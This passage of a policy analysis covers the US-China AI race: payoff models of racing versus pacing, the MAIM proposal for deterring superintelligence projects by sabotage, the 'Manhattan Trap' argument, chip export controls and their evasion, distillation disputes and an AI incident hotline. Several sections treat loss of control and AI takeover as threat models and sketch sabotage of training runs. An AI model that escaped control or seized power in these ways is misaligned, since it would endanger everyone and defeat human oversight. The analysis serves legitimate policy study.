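In the model, less enmity or a higher μ always makes the race safer. The effect of knowledge is more surprising. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams.

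| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

If neither of two teams knows anything about who is ahead, each has an even chance of finishing first. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance a little, but it also makes the AI more dangerous in cases where the team would have won anyway. If both teams know everything, the leader can see exactly how far behind the other is and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between them. With e = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

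In the second row, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, though total ignorance is still the safest. A weak team that can't see its rival cuts corners in case it is behind, while one that can see its rival may find that it has room to be careful.

News that the gap between the two countries is narrowing may be harmful if it arrives without any news about safety, but that isn't a reason to stop testing each other's models. In the race model, the dangerous knowledge is about capability, and the teams can't observe each other's precautions or bargain over them. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

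The risk also depends on the number of competitors. In the safest case in the table, the chance of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 60 per cent with five.

### A worked game

A simpler game shows when restraint becomes rational. Two countries each choose whether to race or to pace, which means developing AI slowly enough to test it properly. If both pace, each gets 52. If both race, each gets 4. If only one races, a disaster happens with probability q, and each country then loses 100. If there is no disaster, the racer gets 100 and the other country gets 20.

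The numbers are illustrative, but 52 and 4 can be read as average payoffs. Suppose each country has an even chance of finishing first when both make the same choice. Each would then average 60 if nothing went wrong. A 5 per cent risk of disaster lowers that average to 52, and a 35 per cent risk lowers it to 4.

A country that races alone expects a payoff of 100(1 − q) − 100q, or 100 − 200q. The country that paces while the other races expects 20(1 − q) − 100q, or 20 − 120q.

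At q = 20 per cent, a country that races alone expects 60, compared with 52 if both pace themselves. The country left behind expects −4, compared with 4 if it races too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet when both race, each expects 4 instead of 52.

At q = 30 per cent, the lone racer expects only 40, so neither country gains by breaking away from mutual pacing. But the country that paces alone expects −16, so neither wants to be the only one to pace. Both outcomes are now stable, and the choice depends on trust. If a country thinks the other will pace with probability p, it should pace when

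52p − 16(1 − p) > 40p + 4(1 − p),

which means p above 62.5 per cent. The switch between the two games comes where 100 − 200q = 52, at q = 24 per cent.

| Risk if one races alone (q) | Lone racer expects | Lone pacer expects | Confidence needed before pacing makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | −4 | No confidence is enough |
| 25% | 50 | −10 | 87.5% |
| 30% | 40 | −16 | 62.5% |
| 35% | 30 | −22 | 54% |

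Below about 13 per cent, a lone racer is so unlikely to cause a disaster that the other country does better to stay out of the race than to join it.

Promises alone shouldn't make either country much more confident that the other will pace. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). A country that secretly intended to race would also want to encourage that hope, because at q = 30 per cent it expects 40 if the other paces and 4 if it doesn't. Early warning, which verification could provide, would help more. If a country that paced could detect the other's race soon enough to get an expected 0 instead of −16, it would need only 25 per cent confidence that the other would pace.

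A 24 per cent chance of disaster is a very high threshold for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The threshold is so high here because, in the game, a disaster is only as bad as victory is good. If the payoff for disaster were −1,000 and nothing else changed, the switch to restraint would come at about 4 per cent.

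Researchers who disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma often disagree about how much harm an AI disaster would do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone becomes less secure, and both race. The paper argues that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while losing control of AI is a more distant one. Some leaders may well think this way, but the formula has no term for disaster, so it could hardly have produced a reason to stop.

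*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the harm a disaster would do, varying it while holding the risk from racing at 15 per cent. When the harm is small, both countries race. When it is larger, they can face the same problem of trust as in the worked game, and when it is very large, both pause without needing to trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses and the country behind sees a chance to overtake it, which is what many Americans fear from China. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

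### Firms, guesses and second chances

The real race has many more than two players, including companies and smaller states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also acknowledges this weakness in its own two-player model. If DeepSeek closed, OpenAI would still have to compete with Google. A government can pace AI development only if it can make its companies do so, which would be easier for Beijing than for Washington.

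Nobody knows q either, and the two governments may guess differently. Qian told Mint that researchers in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are further ahead. Suppose Washington puts q at 30 per cent and Beijing at 15. Beijing would still prefer to race, and if Washington knew that, it would race too. Evidence that both governments accept is therefore more useful than evidence that greatly alarms only one of them.

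The game is also played only once, whereas companies release new models every few months. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated version with companies as players. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The risk from unsafe choices builds up until the race ends after a hidden number of rounds. In a repeated race, a country can respond to what its rival did in the last round. Suppose the worked game at q = 20 per cent were repeated, and both countries would race forever after either broke a pact to pace. Pacing would then be rational for a country that valued each future round at least a seventh as much as the one before it.

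That result is encouraging, but it holds only if there is a next round. If one country gains a decisive lead, the other can't punish it afterwards for breaking a promise. Believing that such a lead is possible therefore makes winning seem more valuable and removes the main reason to keep a promise.

### Is Beijing in the same race?

We have assumed so far that both countries are pursuing the same goal, but many people who study China doubt that its government is racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

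The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argued that most of the influential policy advisers in Beijing did not think AGI was imminent, and that the leadership had not made it a national target. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) likewise found that officials in Beijing talked about industrial uses while some in Washington talked about a race to AGI. Beijing's goals for 2030 were an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) still described a government preoccupied with AI that it could spread through the economy, monitor and steer.

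Chinese companies' behaviour partly fits this. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, they compete on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models that other developers derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and argued that wide use helps Chinese companies improve their models and win more users.

American companies also stand to gain from describing AI as a race. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used such warnings to seek military contracts and lighter regulation. Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, which warns that a bid for dominance could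 start a conflict.

The evidence that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI has become stronger. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, have talked openly about AGI. Wu announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, which the American Enterprise Institute cited as a reason not to pause. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI a very plain idea.

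Official language is competitive too. This spring the Party journal *Qiushi* published a survey of the industry titled *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). In May, Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state think tank that gave loss of control a "medium-low priority", wrote in the same journal that speeding up AI was a strategic question for China. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

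None of this proves that Beijing has a crash programme for superintelligence. Wu was also promoting a cloud business, and his $53 billion is small beside the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. The government's treatment of chips is better evidence than speeches. Brookings notes that when Washington relaxed its limits on Nvidia's H200, Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government racing to build AGI would probably have bought as many chips as it could.

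But China may emphasize adoption partly out of necessity. Brookings attributes the emphasis to shortages of chips and money as well as to policy, and Beijing's aims could grow once Chinese factories make enough good chips. The government seems to want to catch up with the United States in general AI, but to spend most of its effort on using the AI that already exists.

Some in China also urge caution. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in an interview with a People's Daily commentator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatened human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on the subject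 in such an authoritative outlet. But the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that the danger still seemed distant.

The payoffs depend on China's aims. If Beijing cared mostly about adoption and valued winning alone at 80 instead of 100, it would prefer mutual pacing once q passed about 16 per cent. But at q = 20 per cent Washington would still race, and Beijing would then do better to race too. An American belief that China is racing towards superintelligence could therefore help make it true. Chinese leaders who doubted that AGI was near might also change their minds if they saw how badly Washington wanted it.

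### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect trust to solve the problem. They propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument has five steps:

1. If a rival builds superintelligence and controls it, the rival can dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. Either outcome threatens a state's survival.
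2. States can find out about such a project, because the data centres are large and most AI companies are easy to spy on.
3. They can also disable it. They might bribe an employee to corrupt the training data, attack the cooling system with malware or, as a last resort, bomb the building.
4. The developer can't prevent this. A large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.
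5. Each state knows all this about the others, so none of them makes an open bid for dominance.

They think the United States and China are already in this standoff. It would have to be maintained, as nuclear deterrence was. The two governments should make clear which actions would count as an escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. The standoff is meant to allow time for better arrangements.

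The idea has some historical support. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges. But neither case shows that the threat of sabotage made a country give up its nuclear programme.

Detection is the weakest step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to sabotage it. Reading a company's messages may reveal its plans, but watching its hardware may not, because the company could begin dangerous research on the same chips that served its customers last week. Secret sabotage also deters poorly. Training runs often fail on their own, so an attack can look like an ordinary fault, and a developer that doesn't realize it was attacked won't be deterred. A developer may also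 mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

The danger of escalation could grow as companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, threatening missile strikes may be the only way left to stop them. A strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, and the attacker would have to hope for a limited response. The two countries could already go to war over Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

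MAIM also lacks an obvious red line. In April 2025, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligence, published a critique setting out the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas a company can hand over research to AI gradually, and nobody has agreed how much is too much. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds among the problems that have no tidy solution. They also say that a project can expect an attack if any rival thinks its risks unacceptable, which leaves developers with no fixed limit to stay within.

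MAIM is more convincing as a warning than as a plan. An open American or Chinese bid for a monopoly would frighten the other country enough to invite some kind of attack, and officials should take that into account. But fear of attack may not reliably stop them from trying.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In reply, Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions that would justify a race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

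If superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, a rational rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Washington could avoid this risk only if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. The first contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the second is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. The third requires a close race, so an attack is most likely when the American lead is large enough to seem safe.

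The argument about losing control is similar. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could presumably defeat those of the country that built it. Such a system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would also leave its developers the least time to learn to control it.

Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman worry about American democracy, but the Party also has reason to worry, because whoever controlled such a system inside China could do without the rest of the leadership. According to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, Chen's September article ranked threats to China's political security high among the dangers of AI, although he was thinking mainly of foreign enemies.

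Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. This corresponds to the worked game when q is above 24 per cent. Their argument won't persuade someone who expects AI to bring gradual military gains, but that person has less reason to rush towards superintelligence. It also won't persuade a leader who would rather risk a catastrophe than lose to a rival, and the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" suggests that some people think that way.

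Their optimism about checking an agreement is harder to accept. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy, like a secret weapons laboratory, and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Today the most advanced projects belong to companies that sell their models to the public and also use them for research. An inspector who found a data center full of chips would still have to work out whether the company was using them to serve customers or to do research.

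## Chip controls, model copying and critical minerals

Outsiders cannot easily tell what the chips in a data centre are doing, but only a few companies can make them, and nearly all of those companies depend on American technology. Since October 2022 the United States has therefore tried to slow Chinese AI by controlling who gets the hardware. China has responded by restricting minerals that American chipmakers and weapons makers need. Both governments have suspended some of these measures in trade deals, so they might also be able to trade them for commitments on AI safety.

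### How the chip limits work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls and rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which are twice as long, so its TPP is the same.

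The first rule also limited how fast chips could exchange data with each other, so Nvidia slowed those connections and kept selling China chips that were otherwise much the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended that. A data-centre chip now needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Without the density test, a company could avoid the 4,800 threshold by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Some slightly weaker chips need a licence too.

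| Chip | TPP | Position for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,400 | Made to fit the 2023 limits; Washington has required a licence since April 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,800 | Chinese product |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | American licences case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Washington has not approved sales |

When a chip needs an export licence, US officials can either presume that they will refuse or judge each application separately. In January 2026 they moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit a seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to American customers. The buyer must keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment.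 Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that the chips face a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxes the chips as imports.

Controls on chips would achieve little in the long run if Chinese factories could buy the machines to make chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) restricted those machines. The most important are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never delivered one to China. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines to print a single layer in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

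The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American authority over equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The December 2024 package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip at the speed it needs. Chinese companies struggle to make this memory, so a shortage can delay processors that are otherwise finished.

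Until 2024, Huawei obtained a large number of processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary that hid the real customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise.

### The rule of 16 November

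Chinese companies could still rent access to AI chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after Washington tightened its rules on China. Data centres in those countries sold computing time to Chinese customers, apparently legally.

Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence for two kinds of advanced chip shipment. The first is to a data centre anywhere in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant volumes" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The second is to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever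 the customer is, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports the shipments.

The data-centre requirement also applies after delivery. A Malaysian operator that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before renting a significant volume of them to a Chinese customer. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February, or face "future export restrictions". The department threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

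National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, that many H200s would take about four months to train a model with the compute estimated earlier for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's law starts to apply. So a small Chinese laboratory could still train a respectable model on rented chips, but a company could not rent enough of them to match the American leaders.

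Chinese customers may still find ways round the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as one, so a company could try renting smaller amounts of computing from unconnected centres. This would work better for running models for customers than for training them, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. US officials will find it hard to verify that chips in a place such as Johor are used only for that purpose.

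The department claims that such unlicensed rentals were already illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, traced the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to November 2023. But that guidance concerned exports to such companies, not rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over such rentals, which suggests it did not already have that power. A data-centre company could use both facts in court.

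Some of America's partners will also suffer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies. Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption if they lack approval.

### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing let in very few of the chips. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) called deliveries negligible. By August, the Chinese government was approving individual imports but making companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips. Three months later Washington restricted the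 use of chips outside the mainland too.

Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report, says several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume.

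Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. At a rough price of $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips, while the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $15 billion. Nvidia may have recorded most of those sales in other quarters, it may still own most of the chips, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

Chinese companies have not been able to buy Nvidia's best chips legally since the controls began in October 2022. The Trump administration refused to allow sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and Nvidia has since moved on to a newer family, Rubin.

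### Smuggling

A smuggler typically sets up a company in a third country, buys servers in its name and sends them on to China. The scale of the smuggling is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.

The November rule requires sellers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide the information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping. This should catch careless front companies, but a patient smuggler can still produce convincing paperwork, so officials will sometimes need to visit the data centre and count the servers.

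Enforcement also depends on whether officials want to act. Bessent criticized the absence of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, from the trade blacklist. Senator Maria Cantwell has asked why Commerce did nothing after it received a classified warning about the company in May, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). An administration that wants good relations with Beijing can enforce strict rules leniently, which makes the controls easier to use in negotiations but less reliable.

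### Distillation

A company short of chips can also save computing power by learning from a stronger model. It sends the model a large number of questions, often asking it to show its reasoning, and throws out the poor answers. It then trains its own model to give the answers that remain. In mathematical terms, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

Here x is a question, y is the stronger model's answer, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the weaker model, with parameters θ, gives that answer.

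Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service. In his April memo, Kratsios accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic had published the most detailed evidence in February. It said it had traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and that these accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

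If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Distillation on that scale can't replace a model's basic training, but it could help a lot with post-training, where a small number of good examples can teach a skill. DeepSeek's R1 paper described using about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to reason, so even 150,000 could be useful.

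Chinese officials reject the accusations. DeepSeek said during the peer review of its *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that web pages in its training data contained some of them. That is plausible, since chatbot text is common on the internet, but it doesn't explain the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's evidence, which came from its own account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported chip controls. Many people found its complaint about copying hypocritical, since it had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated books it had collected.

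American companies have responded by restricting access. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. A much broader suspension in June 2026 cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Restricting access by nationality is a poor way to prevent distillation. It shuts out people who are unlikely to copy a model, such as a Japanese doctor, and people who already open accounts under false names can also lie about their citizenship.

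### China's minerals

China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, which goes into radar and power chips. It is also a leading producer of germanium, used in fibre optics and night-vision lenses, and of antimony, used in ammunition and flame retardants. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed for the strong magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. These materials are fairly cheap and often needed in small quantities, but a new refinery takes years to build.

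In December 2024, a day after Washington introduced new controls on chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamond to the United States. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The next month, Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. China announced wider controls that October, but after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it suspended several of its measures for a year.

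VOA (2026) reports that the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials is suspended until 27 January 2027, about two weeks after the trade truce ends. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that general licensing and the prohibition on sales to American military users remain in force. Chinese officials can therefore still delay a shipment without restoring the ban.

People got around China's export ban, much as they get around the American chip controls. In 2025 Reuters traced unusually large shipments of antimony to the United States through Thailand and Mexico. China's leverage will also weaken as the United States and its allies open more mines and refineries, so Beijing has a reason to use that leverage in the next few years.

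### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, including the H200s that Washington and Beijing have been arguing about. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out using force to take it. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but doesn't say whether it would fight to defend the island.

A war or blockade around Taiwan could stop the supply of new American AI chips. Existing data centres would keep running, but the industry would largely stop expanding until factories elsewhere could replace Taiwan's. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but the chips also need specialised packaging, and most of that work is still done in Taiwan.

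Chip controls may have made the dispute over Taiwan slightly more dangerous. When Chinese companies could buy freely from TSMC, a war would have cut both countries off from the best chips. Now the United States would lose far more of its AI chip supply than China would. Chinese military planners might take that into account, and American planners might feel more pressure to defend Taiwan.

There is no evidence that Xi thinks this way, and China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry. In a war, China would also lose most of its trade with rich countries and the ordinary Taiwanese chips in its phones and cars. Chip supply is therefore unlikely to determine whether there is a war. But it makes a crisis over Taiwan harder to keep separate from the AI dialogue, because sanctions would probably start with chips and minerals.

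### Do the controls buy time for safety?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect America's lead. Supporters who worry about AI accidents add that a lead gives American companies time to be careful.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough test of the first claim. GPT-5 used 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which is four doublings, and scored 5 points higher. Moonshot also had three more months to use better methods, which could have added up to 3.5 points at the frontier's usual pace. The four doublings therefore added between 5 and 8.5 points in total, so each was equivalent to between one and two months of progress.

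By that estimate, a sale that doubled China's compute would shorten the American lead by a month or two. The entire sixteenfold advantage would account for four to seven months, about the size of the lead. This match doesn't independently confirm the estimate, which comes from only two of the models used to measure the lead. Epoch also considers its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and any distillation by Moonshot would make extra compute look less useful than it is. Even so, the controls probably preserve some of the lead, though no single shipment matters as much as speeches in Washington suggest. They probably do more to limit how much Chinese companies can use finished models.

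It is much less clear that anyone uses the time for safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see how far ahead it is spends its whole lead on safety. But OpenAI's nearest competitors are in California, and Google or Anthropic might be only weeks behind. OpenAI therefore can't spend six months on extra testing just because DeepSeek is six months behind.

The controls don't slow down the American companies either. The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, but Nvidia said it had enough other orders to fill the gap, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Many of the chips that Chinese customers can't use will go to American companies that are already racing. The controls could allow more time for safety work if American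 companies agreed to slow down together, or if their government made them, but otherwise they mostly give the United States an advantage.

### Do they make China self-sufficient?

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Restrictions on finished chips do give Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, but restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. So far, the shortage of machines and memory seems to have had the stronger effect.

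Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has about four-fifths of the H200's processing performance, so the year's planned output would match fewer than 500,000 H200s, which is less than the number reported to be in Hong Kong. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and Huawei's actual output may differ from its plan. But China couldn't yet replace foreign chips without losing a large amount of computing power.

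Beijing restricted the H200s anyway. It also set up its first big national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls began. Selling China more chips would therefore not have persuaded it to stop pursuing self-sufficiency. The controls have probably made that effort more urgent and more popular with Chinese companies, which used to prefer Nvidia's products and now have good reason to fear depending on them.

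Chip controls do some damage to trust, but the two governments can evidently keep bargaining through a chip dispute. After the November rule, China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures. Three days later Xi greeted Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and the following week the ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban.

The way Washington made the rule may do more harm than the rule itself. Chinese companies rented chips in line with published American advice, and Washington now tells them that the rentals had always been illegal. Chinese officials will remember this when Washington asks them to accept its assurances about AI.

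### Trading controls for safety

The two governments have already made a deal in which each suspended some of its export controls. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that would have extended blacklist restrictions to many affiliates of listed companies. China suspended its wider rare-earth controls at the same time. Both governments could watch the shipments, and either could restore its restrictions quickly if the other cheated.

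A safety commitment is much harder to trade in this way. If the United States delivered 100,000 Blackwell chips in return for a Chinese promise to test models before release, China would keep the chips even if it later broke the promise. The H200 episode also suggests that Washington might be offering something Beijing doesn't want, because the Chinese government is trying to get its companies to stop buying older American chips.

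Rented computing would be a better offer. Washington could license a data centre in Malaysia to serve a Chinese company above the 12 million TPP limit if the company tested whether its models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks before publishing the weights. If the company broke the terms, the operator could switch off its access within hours. The licences could start small and last a few months at a time. The United States would give up a little of its lead, perhaps a month or two if the rentals doubled China's compute, and would have to accept that some of the research the rentals made possible could have military uses.

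China would lose more than it might seem. Its companies would depend on computing that Washington could withdraw during any dispute, and some would have less reason to buy from Huawei. Beijing would also dislike a foreign government setting safety conditions for Chinese companies. It might accept the same tests if Chinese regulators ran them under their own rules and Washington committed to a fixed notice period before cancelling a licence for reasons unrelated to safety. Washington could also ask for a longer suspension of the mineral ban, but tying the safety tests to gallium would give each government another way to wreck the tests.

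The November rule leaves room for such an arrangement. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, and Commerce is taking comments on the rule until 19 January. In Miami, Trump could therefore offer Xi a small trial without asking Congress for a new law. He would still have to defend it to members of both parties who already think he has been too generous with chips.

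## How an AI incident channel would work

In September, the two governments agreed to set up a line for reporting AI accidents, which would require much smaller concessions from each than a bargain over chips. They did not define "incident". They also did not explain how the line would operate or which agencies would use it, as VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted just after the Washington summit.

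It isn't clear whether the line is working. In a programme that CCTV News published on 5 October, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood that it was already running. But The Straits Times reported that on 10 November Bessent was still talking about an agreement to establish it. No known public document since then describes how the line works.

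The line is also only one part of the arrangement. Before an American official can warn Beijing, a company has to notice a problem and tell the government, which then has to decide whether the problem is serious. Once the warning arrives, someone in Beijing has to trust it, answer it and act on it.

| Step | What exists | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects the incident | Companies' own monitoring, and complaints from victims | How long companies must keep records of what their agents do |
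| The company tells its government | China's four-hour rule for serious network incidents; state laws and a White House demand in the United States | A federal duty with penalties |
| The government judges how serious it is | A Chinese guide with four grades for AI incidents; an American scale from 0 to 5 for cyber incidents | A shared threshold |
| One capital sends a message to the other | The September agreement | Host agencies, staff and working hours |
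| The other capital authenticates and answers it | Nothing public | Codes, backup contacts and a deadline for replying |
| Both contain the damage | Nothing public | Which technical details each must share |
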